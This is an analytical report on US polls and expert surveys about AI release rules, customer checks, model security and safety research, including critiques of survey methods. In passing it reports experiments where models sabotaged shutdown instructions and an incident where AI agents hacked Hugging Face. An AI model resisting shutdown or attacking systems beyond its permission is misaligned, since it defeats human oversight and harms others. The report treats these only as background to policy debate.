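# Public opinion on AI release, access, security and safety research, and how far it should guide policy

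## The measures, the respondents and the surveys

Pollsters who study AI policy ask people what the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, should have to do, and whether governments should make them do it. The questions cover how companies release new models, choose customers, protect against theft, and research ways to keep these systems under control. Most of the surveys are American, and an organisation that favours caution ran some of the most detailed ones.

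The usual starting point is a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported that 82% of Americans thought AI or robots needed careful management, a figure they had first published in 2019. The full questionnaire is in *Appendix B*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, then at Oxford), where both worked. Each respondent saw one of three statements, about AI and robots together, AI alone or robots alone, and agreement differed little between them (81.5%, 84.4% and 82.0%). But the statement is very easy to agree with because it leaves open who should do the managing and what a company would have to give up, so the 82% supports no particular measure. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whom people trusted to manage AI in the public interest, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence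 in "tech companies" and 26% in the federal government. They also asked respondents to rate the importance of 13 problems. AI accidents that kill a tenth of humanity or more scored slightly below a milder problem, AI acting against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think that respondents discounted the catastrophe because it seemed unlikely. If so, an "importance" score is a poor guide to how bad people think an outcome would be.

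Polling became frequent in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI widely known. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked three times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. Good led by 35% to 34% in June 2023 and by 48% to 28% in July 2025, and the two tied at 39% in March 2026. By then pollsters were also surveying voters in competitive seats. For *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research and polling group, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026 and also polled ten congressional districts. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers 11 states and 28 districts. The interviews for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) overlapped in the last week of September. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face,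 and on September 29 President Trump announced an agreement for the industry to police itself, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The September polls came after the hack and before the announcement, while the June 2026 polls came before both, so a gap between June and September results may reflect the news as much as differences in the questions.

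### Four families of measures

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and most of the measures below concern who gets to run it and when.

Polls often fail to distinguish between different kinds of rules on release. Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company may use it. An approval rule also makes passing a condition of release. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a questionnaire from the University of Maryland, gives the plainest description of an approval rule for a lay audience. The government, or an independent body that the government has verified, would test whether a program follows regulations and best practice, protects data and resists hacking, and treats groups of people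 without unintended bias. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use". The questionnaire compares this with the testing of new drugs. However, it asks about programs that decide on loans, benefits, insurance claims, hiring and the like, whereas most of the other surveys ask about "the most powerful" models. A respondent could support an approval rule for one kind of program but not the other.

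Staged release means giving a model first to a small or vetted group and widening access as evidence about its risks comes in. Anthropic took the first step of such a release in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software, to a vetted group of defensive partners. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives this episode as background to its poll. Staged release is different from testing, since a company can test a model for months and then release it to everyone at once. The most open form of release is to publish a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

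Customer checks come from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who opens an account. In AI, they mean verifying a customer's identity, and sometimes the intended use, before selling access to a model or to computing power. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who rent their computers. Unlike a staged release, which restricts access for a time, customer checks can stay in place for as long as the company sells the service.

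Model security means protecting a model's weights and the company's systems from theft, sabotage and intrusion. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a public message board. This security failure made Meta's restrictions on access useless. Security therefore belongs with release and customer checks, even though far fewer people have heard of it.

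The last family of measures concerns safety research. Its core is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The wider category adds work on testing, monitoring and controlling these systems. It includes experiments in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down, which the AI Policy Institute cites as its reason for asking about an "off switch". Measures in this family deal with how much money and computing power a company should devote to such research. In July 2023, OpenAI made a pledge, not backed by any law, to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to that date to aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

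### Who answers

Surveys of "the public" cover at least two populations. Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, Verasight and the Program for Public Consultation questioned adults, while the AI Policy Institute questioned likely voters, who matter more to candidates but tend to be older than adults overall. In the institute's own data, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. A sample of likely voters may therefore lean somewhat towards caution, regardless of how the questions are worded.

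Public officials are the legislators, their staff and the civil servants who could enact or enforce the measures. They are few and seldom have time for questionnaires, so samples are small. Experts are people who build AI systems or study their governance. No list of them exists to sample from, so the result depends on whom the researchers think to invite. Only 51 people answered the survey of safety practices that Jonas Schuett and colleagues ran in 2023.

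The views of better-informed members of the public should not be used in place of missing views from specialists in the risks of the most advanced models. Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the 13 governance problems as less important than other respondents did, and supported the development of AI more. But such a degree does not make someone a specialist in those risks, so the finding is weak evidence of what specialists would recommend.

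### How a survey percentage comes about

Pollsters estimate what some 260 million American adults think by questioning a thousand or two of them, so a poll's accuracy depends heavily on how those people got into the sample.

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, draws such samples from a standing panel called AmeriSpeak. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), NORC picks households at random, each with a known chance of selection, from a list that covers about 97% of U.S. households, and recruits them by mail, email, telephone and home visits. The list misses, among others, people whose only address is a post office box. Telephone pollsters get a similar sample by dialling random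 numbers, as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports doing for a May 2026 survey. Fox News's pollsters select voters at random from a national registration list.

People join an opt-in panel by signing up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards so that the group resembles the population. This is cheaper and faster than recruiting people at random. The AI Policy Institute completed its June survey in two days. Academics as well as advocacy groups use the method. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) uses a nonprobability online sample of 5,154 adults. For Zhang and Dafoe, YouGov used a hybrid method, drawing a random target sample of adults and then looking in its own panel for people who matched them.

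Weighting adjusts how much each respondent counts so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents are women, in a population that is half female. Each woman then counts as 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25. If 90% of the women and 70% of the men favour a rule, the raw figure is 82% and the weighted figure is 80%. Real surveys adjust for many traits at once. The Program for Public Consultation weighted by nine, including income, home ownership and party, and its weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent could count 18 times as much as another. The correction is usually modest. In the 2018 survey, weighting lowered the share who "totally" agreed with the statement on AI and robots from 53.2% to 51.4% of those who saw it. Weighting cannot correct for a difference on a trait that nobody measured. People who fill in online surveys for small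 payments might be more at ease with technology than their neighbours of the same age, sex and schooling, and weighting by those three traits would not remove that difference.

The margin of error describes how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. If half of them favoured a rule, the margin for a simple random sample would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,320), or 2.7 percentage points, meaning that in 95 of 100 repetitions of the survey the result would be within 2.7 points of the true figure. Weighting respondents unequally makes the estimate less precise. Annenberg reports a "design effect" of 1.67, which makes its survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the ±3.48 points that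 Annenberg reports, so a result of 50% is consistent with any true figure from about 46.5% to 53.5%.

Pollsters differ in how much they widen the margin of error to allow for weighting. Quinnipiac and the Program for Public Consultation each questioned 1,202 adults, but Quinnipiac reports ±3.5 points and the Program ±3.0. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives ±2.8. Quinnipiac includes the design effect in its margins, as its May survey states. The Program's figure leaves little room for one, and its apparent extra precision is probably an artefact. Margins widen quickly for subgroups. The AI Policy Institute's sample included about 339 Republicans, which gives a margin of more than five points either way even before any allowance for weighting, so a gap of two or three points between the parties is indistinguishable from none. With an opt-in panel, the margin also depends on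 the assumption that weighted volunteers answer as a random sample would, which no formula can check.

The wording of a question can change a result by more than the margin of error. In a forced-choice question, the respondent picks between two stated policies, usually with a "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute used this format for most of its policy questions. Agree-or-disagree questions are open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Respondents who had no opinion before the survey may make one up on the spot, which researchers call a non-attitude. People may also answer sincerely about an issue that has low salience, meaning that it matters little to them compared with other issues, especially when they vote.

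### The recurring surveys and their sponsors

Much of the evidence on the measures above comes from six surveys. Besides those already introduced, they include *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, which also funded it, and a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with America's technological rivalry with China.

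| Survey | Field dates | Respondents and margin | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 | Opt-in web panels |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 | Mixed: random addresses, random text messages, online targeting |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Random-digit telephone dialling (its usual method) |
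| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Probability panel |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025 | Adults | Probability panel |
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults, ±3.0 | Opt-in web panels |

In the Maryland survey, which takes about 20 minutes, respondents first read background on AI. For the testing proposal, they then read and rate five arguments in favour and five against before giving a verdict. The survey's percentages therefore describe what people conclude after a briefing, while the other surveys come closer to measuring what people ordinarily think.

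Of the sponsors, the AI Policy Institute has the most direct stake. It favours a more cautious path for AI, and in *New Polling* it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about an urgent need. The AI Policy Network, which appears beside it there, calls for AI legislation. The Special Competitive Studies Project also makes policy recommendations, with a focus on American competitiveness. Voice of the People, a non-profit that works with the Maryland programme, has a different interest, because it publishes surveys to show where Republicans and Democrats agree. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC do not exist to promote any AI policy. Verasight sells survey research and benefits commercially from attention to its polls.

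A stake of this kind mainly affects which questions a pollster asks and which answers it headlines, and does not make the numbers wrong. Outsiders can check some of this for the AI Policy Institute, because it publishes the full wording of every question and says that it paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them. It also reports that YouGov re-ran a set of its questions in 2023 and got closely similar results. This is some reassurance about the panel but not about the wording, which was identical both times.

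## What experts and officials recommend

A spring 2023 survey is still the most prominent attempt to find out what specialists want from AI companies. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked people who build or study advanced AI to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey defined AGI labs as companies that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. All seven researchers who ran the survey worked at GovAI.

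### Fifty statements and 51 respondents

The researchers picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and finally added some people from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and job, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five respondents reported working at AI labs, 13 in academia, 13 at think tanks or non-profits, and none in government. Some gave more than one affiliation.

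Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (scored −2) to "strongly agree" (scored 2), or chose "I don't know". They had to answer 30 of the statements. The other 20 were optional, and only 36 to 39 people answered each.

Respondents supported almost every statement on the list. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each of the five highest-scoring statements, which called for risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave. The table gives the results for eight statements on release, access, security and research. The remaining respondents in each row neither agreed nor disagreed.

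| What AGI labs should do | Agree | Of which strongly | Disagree | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92.2% | 49.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 84.3% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Screen customers (KYC) before they can use powerful models | 86.8% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 84.3% | 41.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 51 |
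| Comply with information security standards | 78.4% | 60.8% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 51 |
| Build up to military-grade information security | 88.2% | 58.8% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Protect against espionage | 97.4% | 71.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 38 |
| Publish their alignment strategy | 89.7% | 48.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 39 |

Each respondent accounts for two or three percentage points here, so small gaps between rows mean nothing. Staged deployment got 92% agreement, but nearly half of those who agreed did so only "somewhat", whereas 92% of respondents agreed *strongly* with risk assessment before deployment. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statement about staged deployment was too general, because the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances.

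Open-sourcing split the respondents more than any other item in the table. More than half strongly favoured the restriction, but seven people opposed it, even though the statement lets a company publish its weights if it can show that doing so is sufficiently safe. Some of them may have objected to making the developer prove safety, but the survey did not collect reasons.

The low figure for security standards, however, is mostly due to the question's wording. It named two technical standards as examples, and seven respondents chose "I don't know". Of the 44 who gave a rating, 40 (91%) agreed. The lack of opposition to customer screening is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statement was optional and 13 of the 51 respondents skipped it.

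Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model was the only practice without majority support (42%). Four others had less than 60% support: notifying people whom a model will harm, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, adopting a general framework for managing risk across the company, and letting rival labs examine a model before release. For two of these, the low support reflected uncertainty more than opposition, since 22% answered "I don't know" about notifying affected people and 25.5% about the risk framework. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement of all 50 statements (16.2%). It is also the practice that would most directly stop a company from releasing a product well ahead of its competitors'.

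Schuett and colleagues report that lab employees agreed with the statements more than others did. The mean score was 1.54 among lab employees, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, and the differences were statistically significant.

This result is hard to rely on. The paper used a Mann-Whitney U test, whose statistic cannot exceed 325 when comparing 25 people with 13, but it reports 325,295 for labs against academia. The test must therefore have treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person's ratings are related, and this makes differences look more certain than they are. The means also conflict with the paper's own results by sector. Averaging the 50 rows of those results gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, so lab employees were no keener than academics.

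No difference between sectors on any individual statement was statistically significant. Lab employees seemed less supportive of notifying a state body before deployment (0.55, against 1.45 in academia and 1.00 in civil society) and of pausing development when dangerous capabilities are found (1.36, against 1.91 for everyone else). They seemed more supportive of letting other labs examine their models (1.22, against 0.33 in academia and 0.17 in civil society). People at companies may plausibly prefer scrutiny by peers to scrutiny by governments, but the groups were so small that a handful of respondents could produce any of these gaps.

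### Is it a consensus?

Schuett and colleagues call their main finding a "broad consensus" and repeat the phrase in *New Survey*, their summary for GovAI's blog. Whether the phrase is accurate depends on who was in the sample and what they agreed to.

Non-response is the smaller worry. A response rate of 55% is high for a survey of AI researchers. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had rejected third-party audits, 54% of those invited would still have supported them. Under the same assumption, support would be 51% for staged deployment and 47% for the restriction on open-sourcing. It is very unlikely that all 41 would have rejected these practices, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most invitees supported the most popular ones.

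But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Of the 33 respondents who allowed publication of their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, including Allan Dafoe, co-author of the 2018 public survey, and one worked at GovAI itself. One was from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. Still, a researcher who thinks that talk of AGI distracts from present harms was much less likely to be invited than one who works on AGI risks.

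The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions and publishes reviews of research, had two evaluators assess the paper. Both rated it highly and found it useful for policy, though the second had a minor conflict of interest (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The first evaluator's main concern was that safety-minded people were over-represented (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). The second, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, saw a circularity, because the researchers took some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, then asked a sample with many lab employees whether labs should do them.

 

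The evaluators' other criticism, that none of the statements mentioned a trade-off, is more damaging. *Unjournal evaluation* quotes the question of whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". Someone who would accept only a week's delay and someone who would accept a year's both count as agreeing. The statements also don't specify when a lab should act, so one respondent may have been thinking of the following year and another of the period just before AGI.

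Schuett and colleagues had already conceded most of this in their paper. They say that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support for a principle gives others something to turn into detailed rules. That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a first step, but it does not justify treating 98% agreement as support for any particular rule. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who have experience of the burdens such rules impose in practice.

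The ranking of the statements is probably more informative than the level of agreement. Whatever made these respondents inclined to agree applied to all 50 statements, so it cannot easily explain why they supported audits so much more than notifying a government. The ranking still needs some caution, because the wording varied in strength. For example, labs "should" deploy in stages, but should only "strongly consider" keeping powerful models behind an interface they control.

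### Later surveys asked harder questions

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) had 76 experts rate 27 measures for their effect on several kinds of large-scale risk and for technical feasibility. Third-party audits and risk assessments before deployment again came out near the top, along with incident reporting and the sharing of security information. Experts called customer screening, which nobody had opposed in 2023, infeasible more often than any other measure, although only 9% did so. Uuk and colleagues warn that these ratings are not endorsements, since an expert can think a measure would work and still find it too costly. Only a quarter of the 303 experts invited replied, and three of the paper's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in the development of the most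 powerful models.

Experts agreed less when surveyed about details. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered predefined points beyond which a company must do more to reduce risk. A threshold might be based on what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm, or how much computing power was used to train it. In September and October 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts responded to some or all of 98 statements. The sample was broader than in 2023. It came mainly from a network of experts that advises the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and also included AI researchers from outside that network.

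These experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most also thought that a company should tell the public when it crosses one. But they did not agree on what further steps the company should take, and those steps are the ones that would cost it money. They were also divided over basing thresholds on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Schuett and colleagues add that the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and so may have implied that they are. The number of respondents also fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

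Experts who favour precautions may not expect them to be enough. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise. *New paper*, a post announcing the results, says 272 experts took part and defines catastrophe to include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts expected harm to be less severe if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but even then they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for several risks, including those from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. The study ranks risks and does not test company practices individually, so it cannot show which of the 50 practices would make the most difference.

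### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

Some of the practices were in use before the 2023 survey. Schuett and colleagues note that all three leading labs already did red teaming and that OpenAI listed customer screening among its safety best practices. They hoped their results would help good practices spread between companies, then into technical standards and eventually into law.

Companies and governments have adopted some of these measures, though it would be hard to show that the survey had much influence. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would let independent experts help test their models before release and would invest in protecting unreleased weights. More companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, pledging to publish thresholds for severe risks. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers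 of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

These rules mostly cover the practices that experts liked best. Neither law bans publishing model weights or requires companies to release models in stages, as Anthropic chose to do with Claude Mythos.

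The most recent comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. The institute also sent companies a questionnaire with six questions about external testing before deployment and three about internal deployment (a company's own use of its models). Grades for whole areas are weak evidence of whether a company follows a given practice, and the institute has its own position on how cautious companies should be.

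### Local officials in the United States

Evidence on officials is thinner and concerns more general questions. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% (roughly 65% across both years). It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

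The statement about regulation is as easy to agree with as the one that 82% of the public accepted in 2018, so the officials' views on specific policies are more useful. When asked what would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, 72% of them chose regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", and 52% supported audits of AI used in hiring. But 58% rejected a universal basic income, which suggests that they were not simply agreeing with every proposal.

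The local officials surveyed would not write the rules for OpenAI or Google. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel informed enough to do so. Hatz and colleagues argue that local policy still matters because it can shape state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington State. Even so, the survey is a poor guide to what members of Congress think about customer screening or open weights.

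### Where experts and the public differ

Pew Research Center compared the public with experts more directly in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

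The gap between experts and the public almost disappeared on regulation. When Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts chose "not far enough". Similar majorities wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. So optimism about AI does not seem to make experts much less willing to regulate it, at least when the question doesn't specify the regulation.

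However, Pew's experts and the 2023 respondents are different kinds of expert. Pew drew its sample from people who present papers at AI conferences, many of whom have never worked on safety or governance, while GovAI sought out people who had. Pew does not claim that its sample represents everyone who works on AI.

The comparison is weaker still for the specific measures. GovAI asked experts whether companies *should* do something, on a scale that made it easy to agree. Pollsters often ask the public whether the government should *require* it, and sometimes present an objection alongside the proposal. An expert could want every lab to screen its customers but oppose a law that forces them to, and lab employees' lack of enthusiasm for notifying the state suggests that some would. On customer checks, which 87% of experts supported, the difference between the two questions could fully explain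 a result ten points lower among voters.

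## Release: testing, approval, stages and open weights

When pollsters ask about the release of AI models, they usually ask what the law should require. This avoids the mismatch between "should" and "must" that makes the expert surveys hard to compare with public ones. But pollsters and journalists often treat testing, review and approval as the same thing, and a lawmaker drafting a bill has to choose between them.

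### Five different rules

If the law requires only testing before release, a company can test its own model and release it whatever the results. Under outside review, independent evaluators or the government do the testing. Under government approval, the company must wait for an official body to give permission. If the government instead has a power to block, the company may release the model unless the government steps in. Slow or short-staffed officials would therefore keep a model off the market under an approval rule, but let it through under a power to block. Staged release is more about which customers get the model first than about how anyone checks it.

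A law could combine all five, but people can reasonably support some and reject others. Someone who distrusts officials might want independent evaluators but no government veto. Someone who doesn't want a few firms to have a powerful tool to themselves might want strict testing, followed by release to everyone at once.

### Testing before release

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the wording and results of every question in its June 2026 survey of likely voters. Verasight surveyed adults a week later. The table shows who would check the model under each main proposal in the two surveys, and what respondents read about the consequences of a bad result. Where respondents chose between two approaches, "against" means they chose the lighter one.

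| Pollster | Proposal | Who checks the model | If the result is bad | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Bill requiring safety tests before release | The company | Not stated | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | Formal review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | A process set up by the government | Not stated | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required over voluntary review | The federal government | Not stated | 65% | 22% | 14% |
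| AI Policy Institute | Formal review process under an executive order | Not stated | Not stated | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute | National-security testing before release | Government experts | Not stated | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Verasight | Required independent review before deployment | Third-party evaluators | Not stated | 89% | 11% | – |
| Verasight | Power to block a system "found to pose a risk" | Not stated | The government may block release | 80% | 20% | – |

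The bill requiring tests has the most support of the institute's proposals here, at 71%, and would leave the testing to the companies. Respondents read that it would prevent large-scale harm, but also that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Nothing they read required a company to hold back a model that failed. Some supporters probably took the stated aim of the tests, to "ensure these systems cannot be weaponized", to mean that an unsafe model would never be released, while others may have pictured a round of checks and a report.

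The choice between required and voluntary review is better evidence that voters want review to be mandatory, because the options differ only in whether a company can refuse the same government test. However, respondents saw no arguments on this proposal, whereas the institute attached an objection to most of its proposals.

A second pollster found similar support for required testing among Republicans. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a survey from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Among Republican voters, 71% preferred mandatory independent testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing, and 12% preferred that companies release models without testing. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 62% of Republicans chose required review and 14% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the 62% to 72%, close to the 71% in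 the second survey.

Oddly, the mildest proposal in the table did worst. National-security testing, which would "let" government experts examine models under arrangements the government was already making with companies, won by only 59% to 23%. Much of the difference comes from Democrats. The institute asked six questions in a row about government testing, review or standards. In the two that are not in the table, respondents preferred a focus on safety review to helping companies innovate by 69% to 19%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Across all six questions, Republican support stayed between 61% and 66%, while Democratic support ranged from 56% for national-security testing to 76% for the drug-style review.

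One possible reason is that the national-security question described work by the current administration, and 94% of the Democrats in this sample disapproved of President Trump's performance. Some of them may want testing, but not by his officials.

A change among Republicans fits this explanation. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), from a survey in the week of Trump's inauguration, 63% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to write the government's AI testing office into law. The office was then called the US AI Safety Institute and had been created under Biden. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by June 2026 Republican support for the same step had reached 66%, nearly the same as Democrats' 67%. The later question also included more about national security, so the change of administration may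 not explain the whole rise. Still, lawmakers should not assume that support for "government testing" will stay the same when the administration changes.

Support for the bill on mandatory tests varied far more by age than by party. Democrats and Republicans backed it equally, at 72%, but support was 83% among voters aged 65 and over and only 46% among those under 35. Of the younger group, 32% opposed the bill and 22% were not sure. Only 215 respondents were under 35. If weighting widens the margin of error for this group as much as it does for the whole sample, the 46% could be off by about nine points either way, far less than the 37-point gap between the two age groups.

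### Outside review

Support is highest when the reviewers are independent. In the Verasight survey, 53% of adults strongly supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and another 36% supported it. The question included no objections and no "not sure" option, which helps explain why these figures are higher than the AI Policy Institute's. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows that support barely differed by party, at 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% said that independent experts should conduct safety tests before release.

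The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Claims Journal, companies would have to meet the standards even if this slowed the development of AI. This is stricter than requiring a review, which a company can undergo and fail. It is also one of the few results in which respondents accepted a stated drawback, although they may not have seen slower development as much of one, since nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

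People may prefer independent reviewers because they trust them more. In a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it sells AI models and has proposed mandatory independent testing. But another result from the survey gives that proposal less support. When respondents picked the three steps that would do most to make AI serve humanity, 29% included "independent watchdogs with real power", well below the shares for legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%).

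None of these results settles what "independent" means. A company could choose and pay its own evaluators, as companies do with their financial auditors, and still comply with the rule that Verasight described. That might disappoint respondents who imagined inspectors with no ties to the industry. Publishing the evaluators' results would not prevent a release, but it would let others check their work, and 89% of adults in the Verasight survey also supported requiring companies to publish them.

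### Government approval

An approval rule needs a standard, someone to judge whether a model meets it, and a refusal if the model falls short. Few survey questions include all three. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them to the public. Proving safety is harder than testing for it, because a test can miss a real danger. The question does not name a judge. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, lists it directly after a question on whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, such as developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, to which 63% of adults answered yes. If respondents answered in that order, they had just been thinking about the worst cases.

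The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire is much clearer about refusing approval, although it covers programs used for decisions such as hiring, not specifically the most powerful models. The University of Maryland (2025) reports that majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation. Its researchers concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of AI without constraints. People can therefore want an approval rule and still take its drawbacks seriously, which a yes-or-no question would not show.

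The most striking figure on approval comes from a poll question that combined it with two other policies. In January 2025, Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that respondents preferred "safety mandates" to "no regulation" by 73% to 7%. The AI Policy Institute had polled 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication that covers AI. According to the institute's toplines, "safety mandates" meant that developers of advanced AI would have to adopt safety measures and follow security standards. They could also release a model only after a government oversight board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under "no regulation", developers would face no new rules and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal uses.

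A respondent who wanted any one of these things had good reason to pick the whole package. Suppose a voter values the safety measures at 3, the security standards at 2 and the approval board at −2, because she thinks the board would be slow and political. The package is worth 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 to her, and having no regulation is worth 0. She therefore chooses the package and becomes part of the 73%, even though she would remove the board from a bill if she could.

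This is plausible, because 68% of people in the same survey supported mandatory cybersecurity standards on their own, and only 9% opposed them. Those supporters could account for nearly all of the 73%, so almost everyone in that majority may want the board, or almost no one. A "yes" to the package is evidence that people prefer some regulation of developers to none.

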